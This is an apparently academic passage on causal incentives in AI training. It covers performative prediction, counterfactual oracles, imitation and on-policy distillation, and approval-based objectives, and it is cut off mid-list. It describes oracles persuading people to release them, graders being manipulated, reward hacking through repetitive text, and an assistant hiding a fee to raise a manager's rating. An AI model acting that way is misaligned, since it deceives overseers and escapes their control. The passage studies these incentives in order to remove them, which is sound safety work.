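The two procedures share an environment diagram, in which the forecast affects the company, but have different objective diagrams. Each round of retraining treats the latest outcomes as fixed labels, so it doesn't reward the forecast for having changed them. Its objective diagram is the one for supervised learning, with no control incentive on the company. Retraining still raises the failure rate from 20% to 50%.

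### Stable and optimal points

Machine learning researchers study this problem under the name that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave it. They write θ for the parameters of a model and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on that model's predictions. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution that results from an intervention setting the parameters to θ. With ℓ for the loss, meaning the error on one data point Z, they define two solutions:

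θ_PS = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

θ_PO = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, with those data held fixed while θ varies. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it would produce, so the data change with θ. The stable bankruptcy forecast is 0.5, and the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1.

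Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. The stable solution is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2 and X = 1, the stable forecast is 0.75, which equals the true probability. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, but the true probability is then about 0.77. The influence is too weak in this example to make an extreme forecast optimal, but the optimal forecast still exaggerates the coin's bias.

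They also prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least some minimum amount) and the data do not react too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, they bound the distance between any stable point and any optimal one, but the bound can be too large to show that retraining gives nearly the best result. In the bankruptcy example the bound is 0.6, and every forecast between 0 and 1 is already within 0.5 of the stable one.

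*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how badly a stable model can perform. Let ε be the strength of influence, γ the curvature of the loss, and β how strongly the loss's slope responds to the data. Retraining provably converges when ε is below γ/β. The error on self-produced data is guaranteed to be convex, with a single valley, only when ε is at most γ/(2β) and the data meet a further condition. Between these two thresholds, retraining can settle on the worst model available. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the thresholds are 1 and 0.5, and the bankruptcy example, at 0.6, falls between them.

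Miller and colleagues see this as a reason to aim for the optimum. They propose first estimating how the data react to the model, then choosing the model with that reaction in mind. This makes sense if only accuracy after deployment matters, but it puts the path through people's reactions into the objective diagram. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prefer stable predictions, which they call fixed points, because a fixed point is what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out.

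Fixed points can still be bad for the people concerned, and there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The probability of a run, as a function of the prediction p, is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Under this formula, predictions of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true. Retraining from a prediction of 0.5 drifts down to 0.1, while retraining from 0.7 drifts up to 0.9. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so training for accuracy doesn't favour the safer bank. *Predicting perverse donors* also argues that a prediction could push people into behaviour they would never otherwise have considered. Whether a predictor would find such cases depends on how self-confirming they are compared with mundane predictions, and on how well it can explore them.

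### Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive?

Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its beliefs honestly, provided that the report can't affect the outcome. We might hope that another such rule would keep forecasts honest even when they do affect the outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this fails in general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a case in which the only fixed point is not the optimal report, even though the world dampens the prediction's influence. If they draw the influence at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the optimal report is almost never a fixed point, apart from reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds a penalty for misreports that the overseer discovers.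 Even then, in its models, 0.5 is the only probability strictly between 0 and 1 for which honest reporting is optimal.

With only two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that brings the optimal report as close as they like to a fixed point. But the rule is very uneven. Accuracy near one probability may matter exponentially more than accuracy near another, so a model trained this way might predict well around 2/3 and badly around 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the optimal report arbitrarily close. The team also simulated five-outcome forecasts under randomly generated linear influence. In the 948 runs that finished, the optimal forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities in straight-line distance.

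A forecaster can still influence the outcome when a decision-maker asks for conditional predictions, meaning what would happen under each possible action. These predictions already take the reaction to the forecast into account, but they can affect which action the decision-maker takes. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a good outcome has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it is honest, the decision-maker picks action 1 and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks action 2 and the expected score rises to −0.56, because the result of action 2 is more predictable.

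Hudson's remedy is to use several forecasters and give each its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the world more predictable, because that raises everyone's score equally. Hudson proves that if two or more forecasters know the true probabilities, and the decision-maker acts on the most favourable prediction for each action, then in every equilibrium the forecasters report honestly about the best action and the decision-maker takes it.

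The same scoring also changes the outcome in the bankruptcy example. Suppose the market reacts to the average of two published forecasts, and both start at 1. If one forecaster moves to 0.9, the average is 0.95 and the true probability is 0.77, so that forecaster is closer to the truth and wins. If both start at 0.5, moving to 0.6 puts a forecaster further from the truth than its rival, so neither moves. Competition removes the reward for pushing the company to an extreme, but it leaves the forecast at 0.5, where half of such companies fail.

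### Recent work on retraining

Much of the later research is about how to find stable or optimal models in practice. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* studies how to reach stable points when data arrive one example at a time. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the field and explain why stable models are usually easier to find than optimal ones. Developers can check that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. To check that it is optimal, they have to compare it with every other model, each judged on the data it would have produced, which requires knowing how people would react to models that nobody has deployed. If developers can simulate those reactions well, they can do much of this work without deploying the models.

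The basic theory assumes that the environment reacts to each model as though it were the first one deployed. People who remember earlier models don't react that way, and Kehrenberg and colleagues also cover extensions in which earlier models have lasting effects. They stress that predictions can change outcomes without deliberate manipulation. For example, if a navigation system predicts that a road will be quiet and sends everyone leaving a concert down it, the drivers who follow its advice will make the prediction wrong.

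Sometimes the people using a prediction want it to change the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong. A model retrained on the results could learn that such pupils usually graduate, and the schools might then withdraw the help that enabled them to do so. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also distinguishes wanting a prediction to be accurate from wanting it to bring about a particular outcome, and argues that predictions about people commonly influence what they predict.

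A model's accuracy after deployment is also weak evidence that it hasn't influenced the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient test can tell the two apart. It describes a stable predictor as one that the data it induces cannot show to be suboptimal. An auditor checking the bankruptcy forecast after several rounds of retraining would find that the forecast and the failure rate were both 50%. To discover that the rate was once 20%, the auditor would need records from before the forecasts began, or a group of companies without published forecasts.

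### Counterfactual oracles

The auditor's second option resembles a design that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed for training oracles. They assume the worst about the system, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from its confinement. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. A user submits a question, and the oracle produces an answer that nobody sees yet.
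2. A random draw puts the system in one of two modes.
3. In read mode, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
4. In reward mode, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the second case an erasure event, E. If F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

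R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers earn anything, so the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Since an unread answer can't affect F, the scoring rule works as it should.

Everitt and colleagues draw one diagram for each mode. In read mode, the answer affects the world, but the reward is always 0, so nothing affects it. In reward mode, the world affects the reward, but the answer does not affect the world. Neither diagram has a path from the answer through the world to the reward.

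The comparison of safety frameworks by Everitt, Kumar and colleagues uses a twin network, a single diagram with two copies of the world. In the actual copy, people read the answer and it affects what happens, while in the counterfactual copy nobody reads it. The reward depends on the answer and on the counterfactual outcome. The answer has an arrow to the actual world, but no arrow leads from the actual world to the reward, so the actual world state fails the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive.

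In the bankruptcy example, suppose companies without a published forecast fail 20% of the time. The counterfactual oracle predicts 0.2. When people read this prediction, the risk rises to 0.32, but training does not then raise the prediction to match, so the risk rises no further.

### What the design costs

The oracle's published answers are wrong whenever publishing them changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If no one read the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people read it, a company made 70% of its unread profit plus 60% of the predicted one. For example, a company that would have made 6 instead made 7.8 when the network published a prediction of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. A self-consistent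 forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

Users also never see some of the answers, and the oracle learns only from those. If one question in a hundred goes to reward mode, a hundred questions yield one training example. An automated system must be able to score the answers. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure occurs. Users can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

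*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is erased only in the planning world, the model the system uses to work out its best answer. People can read every real answer, but the result depends on how well that model represents a world without the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, leaves the incentive in place but lets the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe, such as yes and no. People always read the answer, so the design suits questions where reading it doesn't change which answer is best. "Which share will rise most this week?" is a poor question for it, because investors may buy whichever share the oracle names.

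### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism appeared on online forums for AI safety research. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* argues that the design combines familiar machine learning methods. The developers use supervised training, produce the labels without the oracle's influence, keep training throughout deployment, and choose at random which questions become training examples after the oracle has answered them. The post quotes Paul Christiano, who notes that a learner that can't predict this choice will encounter no noticeable difference between training and use.

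**Learning may be too slow.** *Problems with counterfactual oracles* and the discussion below it raise the concern that an oracle that usually receives a reward of 0 will learn slowly or learn the wrong thing. One reply is to skip the training update on answers that people read, instead of recording a 0. The critic accepted that this would solve the problem of misleading zeros, but it does not make useful feedback more common.

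An oracle that is still exploring might produce a dangerous message by chance, and people could still read it after the oracle is shut down. Defenders reply that training doesn't favour such messages, so the chance of producing one at random is tiny. The critic answers that the oracle must then be rewarded often enough to learn before it produces one by chance.

**The grader may not be secure.** One commenter objects that the design only shifts the problem to building an automated grader that a highly intelligent system cannot manipulate. The suggested defence is to produce the label before anything can see the answer, store the answer in a protected place, and compute a simple distance between the two. Another commenter replies that the grader is still a physical device in the same world as the oracle. The post about random selection originally stated that the reward could not be manipulated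 under these conditions, but a note added later withdraws that confidence. In terms of the diagram, the objection is that an arrow from the answer to the grader is missing.

**The oracle may care about later questions.** The argument relies on the oracle maximising only its reward for the current question. A system that cared about how its successors would score might still try to escape in read mode. Developers can restrict the objective to one question at a time, but that doesn't settle whether the trained system would care only about that question.

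Erasing one oracle's answer does not erase the answers of other oracles. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the same companies, and the market reacts to whichever forecast it sees. When the first firm's answer is erased, the second firm's forecast g is usually still public, so the first oracle learns to answer 0.2 + 0.6g. The second oracle learns from the first in the same way, and both settle at 0.5, the same forecast that ordinary retraining reaches. The firms could avoid this by using the same random draw to decide when to erase their answers, so that all the answers are erased together, but they would have to know about each other and cooperate.

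One commenter considers the shutdowns and zero rewards unnecessary and proposes an alternative. The developers make random predictions, choose at random whether anyone reads them, and record the predictions, outcomes and accuracy. They then train the system to maximise the natural direct effect of its prediction, which is the part of its effect on the score that does not come from changing the world. To find this effect, they calculate how accurate the real prediction would be in the world that would have followed a blank prediction.

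## Imitation of a demonstrator

Imitation learning is supervised learning in which the labels are a demonstrator's actions. For a self-driving car, developers record a skilled driver and train a program to steer the same way given the same view of the road. In behavioural cloning, the simplest version, they score each output against the demonstrator's action in the same recorded situation. Developers first train language models similarly, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text.

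Turning the wheel changes what comes next, unlike writing a photo caption. If the developers score the program in a way that credits it for those changes, it could gain by steering into situations where the demonstrator is easy to copy.

### Scoring against the demonstrator's history

The diagram for two steps of a recorded drive looks like this, where the loss is the error that training tries to lower.

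| Variable | Kind of node | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| First situation | Chance | Nothing in the diagram |
| Demonstrator's first action | Chance | First situation |
| Learner's first output | Decision | First situation |
| First loss | Utility | Learner's first output, demonstrator's first action |
| Second situation | Chance | First situation, demonstrator's first action |
| Demonstrator's second action | Chance | Second situation |
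| Learner's second output | Decision | Second situation |
| Second loss | Utility | Learner's second output, demonstrator's second action |

The second situation comes from the recording, so it resulted from the demonstrator's action, not the learner's output. The only directed path from the learner's first output is the edge to the first loss. The graphical test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on the second situation and on everything else except the loss.

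The result also holds if we treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. The policy then has a path to every loss, but each path runs through an output, and no output affects any situation, so the learner can't gain by copying badly now to make copying easier later.

This is a direct application of the 2021 theorem, not a published result about cloning. The closest published diagram is the one for supervised learning with fixed labels in Everitt and colleagues' comparison of safety frameworks.

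Next-token training has the same diagram. The situation is the text so far, and the label is the next token of the document. If the model wrongly predicts the third word of a sentence, it still sees the real third word when it predicts the fourth, so the training gives it no incentive to choose tokens that make later text easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) calls this training "consequence-blind".

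A consequence-blind model may still think ahead. It can more easily predict a chess player's next move if it works out how the opponent will reply. Training also adjusts the model's early computations to help with later predictions, because later positions can draw on them. For example, janus cites evidence that language models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as the name appears, before any question about it. In the diagram, these computations would have a path to later losses, but it would run inside the model, not through the text.

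In the discussion below the post, Caspar Oesterheld separates the two effects with a small three-part model. The first part reads the input, the second predicts the next item, and the third predicts the item after that from the first part's output and the *true* next item. Training may make the first part reduce the accuracy of one prediction to improve the other. But training doesn't adjust the second part to improve the later prediction, because the third part never uses the second part's output. It could do so if the developers replaced the true item with the second part's output, unless they blocked the training signal from flowing back through that output.

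All of this assumes that the training text doesn't depend on the model. Once a model's writing on the web enters the next training set, the model may change what its successors learn from, although, as with the retrained bankruptcy forecast, nothing rewards the model for doing so.

### Scoring the learner's own trajectories

A well-known weakness of cloning is that a small steering error can take the car somewhere the demonstrator never went, where the recordings offer no guidance and further errors become more likely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, summarise an earlier result that if a learner errs at a rate ε in situations the demonstrator encountered, its total error over T steps may be as high as T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

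Developers can address this by letting the learner act and scoring the trajectory it produces. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a second network learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner earns reward when that network classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* describes the method as matching occupancy measures, meaning how often each combination of situation and action occurs. Other methods match only how often each situation occurs.

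The learner's action again influences its score through later situations, since it affects the next situation and therefore the comparison with the demonstrator that determines the score. The developers partly want this, because a car that has drifted towards the verge should learn to steer back. But this influence also gives the learner an incentive to avoid situations in which it would match the demonstrator badly.

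### A fork in the road

Suppose a demonstrator reaches a fork and takes road A or road B with probability 0.5 each. The learner can copy the driving on road A perfectly. On road B, a signal points left or right equally often, and the demonstrator obeys it 96.5% of the time. The learner's camera misses the signal, so the learner can only guess.

A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the learner to the demonstrator. For everything the learner does, we take the natural logarithm of the learner's probability divided by the demonstrator's, and average the results. The unit is the nat. On road B the learner picks each side with probability 0.5, while the demonstrator picks the signalled side with probability 0.965 and the other with 0.035, so the mismatch is

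0.5 × ln(0.5/0.965) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.035) ≈ 1 nat

Let p be the probability that the learner takes road A. If the developers score the learner's own trajectories, the total divergence is

p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5) + (1 − p) × 1

The first two terms measure the mismatch at the fork, and the last is the cost of road B multiplied by how often the learner takes it.

| Probability of A | Mismatch at the fork | Expected mismatch on road B | Total |
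|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Setting the slope to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1, so the best choice is p = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The learner copies the demonstrator's choice of road less faithfully to spend less time on the road where it copies badly. If the unavoidable loss on road B were 3 nats, the learner would take road A about 95% of the time.

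Cloning keeps the probability at 0.5. Its loss also includes errors on road B, but the weight on those errors is how often the *demonstrator* went there, which is always half the time. The learner's choice at the fork affects only the term

−0.5 ln p − 0.5 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5.

Trajectory scoring creates an instrumental control incentive on the road under the formal definition. The alternative decision here is to always choose road B. If we keep the optimal policy's choice of 0.73 but put the car on road B every time, as the alternative would, the total rises from 0.38 to 1.11. The incentive holds under every optimal policy because there is only one.

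The learner avoids a road with invisible signals because the demonstrator is hard to match there, whether or not the road is dangerous. Avoiding it may be sensible, but the learner would still favour road A if that road were more dangerous and the demonstrator were easier to copy there.

### On-policy distillation

Language model developers face this choice when they train a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". They can use cloning, which trains the student on text the teacher wrote, or on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities determine each token's score. Recent reports on Qwen3, GLM-5 and other models describe on-policy distillation or closely related methods.

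Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a typical implementation. Each token's penalty is the logarithm of the student's probability for it divided by the teacher's. The sum of these penalties over the student's whole text equals, on average, the divergence in the fork example, so training on the sum could reward the same steering. The lab instead trains each token only on its own penalty by setting the discount factor, which controls how much credit a token receives for what follows it, to zero.

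*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) uses a number γ between 0 and 1 to set the weight of later penalties in a token's update. At γ = 1 the update includes all of them, and at γ = 0 it includes none. In the fork example, if the penalty for road B arrives one step later, training settles at a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) for road A. This is 0.5 at γ = 0, about 0.62 at γ = 0.5 and 0.73 at γ = 1.

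The stated objective is thus not enough to identify the incentive. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) proves that scoring the student's own text in this way is equivalent to measuring the divergence between whole sequences, but points out that the update used in training is only a "semi-gradient", which leaves out the student's influence on which text it will have to continue. At γ = 0, the objective diagram therefore has none of the environment diagram's arrows from each token to all later text. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) provides a precedent for separating the two diagrams, since it draws the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, even where this differs from the true one.

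Developers usually cut the path for practical reasons. Fu and colleagues show that in the worst case, the noise in the training signal grows with the fourth power of the text's length if each token's signal includes later penalties, but only with the square if it doesn't. In a small simulated task, larger values of the discount factor γ also made training less stable. Thinking Machines Lab found no improvement from values of γ above zero.

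However, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that proper sequence-level methods reduced the divergence faster than token-level ones in an experiment that distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one. A developer who wants the closest match may therefore have a reason to restore the path.

#### Two teachers who disagree

A student can face an unavoidable mismatch even if it can see everything, for example when two teachers disagree. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a student that minimises its average sequence-level divergence from several teachers. The probability of each token is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, multiplied by a value V that depends on everything that could follow and is lower where the teachers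 disagree about what comes next. If the teachers give A and B equal probability, and V is 1 after A and e⁻¹ after B, the student chooses A with probability 0.73, as before.

In one example, an expert teacher has weight 0.9 and an uninformed teacher, which always gives both possible tokens equal probability, has weight 0.1. The expert chooses the correct first token 99% of the time. After the correct token, the expert has strong preferences about the rest of the text, but after the wrong one it also gives both tokens equal probability. The student can therefore match both teachers perfectly on the rest of the text only if it starts with the wrong token.

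Their formula implies that the student chooses the correct first token 98% of the time if the text is one token long, and about 85% of the time if it is 40 tokens long. From 68 tokens onwards, it chooses the wrong token more often than the correct one. A student that learned from the teachers' own text would choose the correct token 94% of the time at any length. Di and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible however small the uninformed teacher's weight is, if the text is long enough.

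#### Collapse without the incentive

Setting γ to zero removes the reward for seeking out text that is easy to match, but a student can end up producing such text anyway. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a successful training run with one that collapsed. In the collapsed run, 99.4% of the student's answers to competition mathematics problems hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's answers, 2.1% hit the limit and none were severely repetitive. Yet even before training, among the student's answers, the teacher's scores favoured the overlong, repetitive ones.

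Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking. They used the immediate, token-level signal, so credit for later text can't explain the collapse. It more likely happens because, once a text has started to repeat itself, the teacher also expects more repetition. Fu and colleagues show an example in which a teacher's probabilities stay close to those of a student stuck in a loop. Thinking Machines Lab had called the divergence "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means the teacher would find the behaviour likely. That may be true token by token, but the teacher almost never writes such repetitive text itself.

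Leaving answers that reached the length limit out of training reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Training the student on example answers first also helped.

### Actions that served the demonstrator's goals

The test shows whether the objective rewards the learner for controlling something, but it doesn't show what effects the copied actions have. Suppose a company clones its best salesperson, who compliments customers to win their trust and plays down rival products. The salesperson does this to make sales. The cloned system isn't rewarded for sales or trust, but it will still do the same things and influence customers just as before.

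According to janus, a consequence-blind system will still produce power-seeking actions when it predicts people who seek power. These actions serve the simulated person rather than the simulator, but that distinction may matter little to the people affected.

The learner may also learn to pursue the salesperson's aim. Recordings can't cover every conversation, so a learner has to work out what the salesperson would do with an unfamiliar customer. It can do this well by representing what the salesperson wants and choosing whatever would achieve it. The system could then find ways to influence customers that the salesperson never used. Cloning rewards accurate predictions rather than sales, but modelling the aim makes predictions more accurate. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the causal paths to the score and not how a network computes its outputs. The diagram of the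 objective also can't settle whether training produces a network with goals of its own.

The safety of pure imitation depends heavily on the demonstrator. Later reinforcement learning on outcomes can also undermine it by restoring the causal path from the agent's actions through the environment to its objective.

### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

A learner without control incentives can still fail badly if the demonstrator acted on information that the learner doesn't have. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe drones that film traffic from above and record the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simple version with binary variables, the expert always earns a reward of 1. A learner that reproduces the recorded frequencies perfectly earns 0.5 on average, because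 it brakes as often as the expert but not always at the right times. They prove that cloning achieves the expert's performance if the learner sees every input the expert used and no hidden factor affects both the action and something else in the diagram.

A related problem appears when a model continues a sequence that includes its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the box with the prize, and a model learns from records that leave out that location.

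1. The model watches the expert open box 1. It correctly predicts a prize, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.
2. The model now has to choose for itself. It has no information, so it picks each box with probability 0.5.
3. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice like the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is still 50%.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, like the neighbour painting the lawn green in the earlier example. The model's choice of box is then no evidence of where the prize is, and the model can learn only from what it finds inside.

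They also simulated a gambling machine with several arms and a slightly unreliable expert who knew which arm was best. In one run, a model that treated its past choices as evidence of which arm was best picked the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20. Models that treated their past choices as interventions tried more arms at first, then mostly settled on the best one.

The same mistake can affect chatbots. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction, and then repeats the error because its own earlier sentence is still in the conversation. The effect is small when the rest of the input makes the situation clear.

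To train a model that avoids the mistake, Ortega and colleagues have the expert state what it would do at each step, penalise the model for any difference, and then let the model's own action determine what happens next. The model now affects its later situations, but training passes no credit back through the sampled actions, so this path stays out of the objective diagram. The method needs an expert who can respond during training, because recorded demonstrations don't show what the expert would have done after the model departs from them. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning* (2022) later proposed inferring the hidden variable from data the model gathers by exploring, and proves that this can recover the correct policy under strong assumptions.

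### A guarantee for a cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues prove that an imitator can stay close to its demonstrator over a whole lifetime, without practice runs or a chance to start again. Their imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it does the following:

1. It selects the most probable models. A model qualifies if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of all the models that are at least as probable, itself included.
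2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the selected models gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
3. It uses any probability left over to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

The imitator acts alone only to the extent that all the plausible models of the demonstrator agree. For example, if one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives 0.5 each, the imitator takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. This also limits the risk of wrongly generalising the demonstrator's aim, because the imitator asks for help more often when the models predict different behaviour in a new situation.

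Let w be the probability that the imitator initially gives to the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays among the selected ones. If it does, the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's, and requests for help become rare. The paper also bounds the KL divergence from the imitator's trajectory to the demonstrator's, which the learner in the fork example minimised but this imitator never optimises. The trajectories stay close because each action is close to the demonstrator's, so nothing rewards the imitator for steering towards easy situations.

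Their last theorem concerns disasters. If an event is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts. The proofs rely on several assumptions:

- The true demonstrator is one of the models on the list, which may be infinite but must be countable.
- α is smaller than w, although the developers don't know w.
- The demonstrator is always available to help.
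- For the results on trajectories and disasters, neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts differently depending on who chose an action.

In this setting the imitator and the demonstrator also see the same history, which excludes the hidden tail lights. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice on choosing α.

The bounds are also very loose. With two possible actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays on the shortlist with probability at least 99%. But even on the first step, the disaster bound is then below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than about once in 10^73,000 tries.

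The imitator did much better in a small simulation, where it recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency and started with about half a million possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. The true demonstrator was among the possible models in every run, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when it is missing.

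## Approval-based objectives

Imitation requires a demonstrator who can do the task. Recognising a good action is often easier than thinking of one, so developers can instead have a person, the overseer, rate actions, and then train the system to choose highly rated ones. An approval-based objective scores each action by the overseer's judgement of it, not by what happens later.

### Act-based and approval-directed agents

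Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an overseer, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because most of these ratings are hypothetical, Christiano can imagine Hugh with powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time to think and even the benefit of hindsight. Arthur could then become much smarter than the real Hugh, and could also advise Hugh or oversee a more capable successor.

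Christiano contrasts this with asking an overseer to score outcomes. That overseer would need to be extremely intelligent, because they would in principle have to evaluate the whole future an action leads to, whereas Hugh only has to judge Arthur's next step.

Christiano later used the term "act-based" for a broader group of systems that serve their users' short-term preferences, including approval-directed agents, systems that imitate their users, and systems that learn what their users currently want. He expects such systems to cope well with errors, because even a system with a crude understanding of people could work out that its user would not approve of being killed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, considered this too optimistic, partly because of how a system trained to predict people might generalise.

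### The path through the overseer's beliefs

Suppose an AI assistant proposes contracts with suppliers, and a manager rates each proposal before anyone signs it.

| Variable | Kind of node | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Company's situation | Chance | Nothing in the diagram |
| Proposal | Decision | Company's situation |
| Manager's beliefs about the proposal | Chance | Company's situation, proposal |
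| Rating | Utility | Manager's beliefs about the proposal |
| Later deliveries | Chance | Company's situation, proposal |

The proposal affects the deliveries, but no arrow leads from the deliveries to the rating. The graphical test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on the deliveries and anything they affect.

An approval-based objective avoids rewarding control of the environment only if training credits each proposal with its own rating alone. If a manager rates an AI assistant's proposals and the developers add up the ratings for a whole year, a proposal in January can raise its score by affecting how the manager rates proposals in June. For example, the assistant might gain by making the manager dependent on it.

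The manager's beliefs still lie on a path from the proposal to the rating. Suppose a contract would get a rating of 0.6 if described in full, but 0.9 if the description omitted a cancellation fee. The optimal policy is to leave the fee out of the description. If we keep that proposal but give the manager the beliefs that the full description would have produced, the rating falls to 0.6, so the agent has an incentive to control the manager's beliefs.

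Developers could use a frozen model of the manager's ratings as the score, which would remove the manager's actual beliefs from the objective diagram. But as with the frozen click model, the ratings model may have learned from past contracts that leaving out a fee earns a high rating.

### Approval given after the results

The manager might instead wait a year and rate each contract on how the deliveries went. This adds an arrow from the deliveries to the manager's beliefs, which creates a path from the proposal through the deliveries to the rating. The assistant then gets higher ratings by choosing reliable suppliers, which the company wants, but also by choosing suppliers who exaggerate their delivery figures.

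A manager who forecasts the deliveries before rating the proposal does not create a causal path from the actual deliveries to the rating, because the forecast depends on the proposal and on what the manager already knows.

Judging actions in advance involves a trade-off, because a manager who has seen the results is harder to mislead with a good description. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 method by Liang and co-authors that shows overseers simulated outcomes to reduce sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities it would be safer to collect judgements in advance and deal with sycophancy in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

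### Decoupled approval

Rating every action before the system takes it can be slow. If the overseer rates an action afterwards, the action may already have changed the overseer or interfered with the channel that carries the rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to train on late feedback without rewarding such interference. The method is a special case of path-specific objectives, which leave chosen causal paths out of the score.

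At each step, the method works as follows:

1. The system observes the current state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
3. It independently draws a second action k, called the query, from the same policy.
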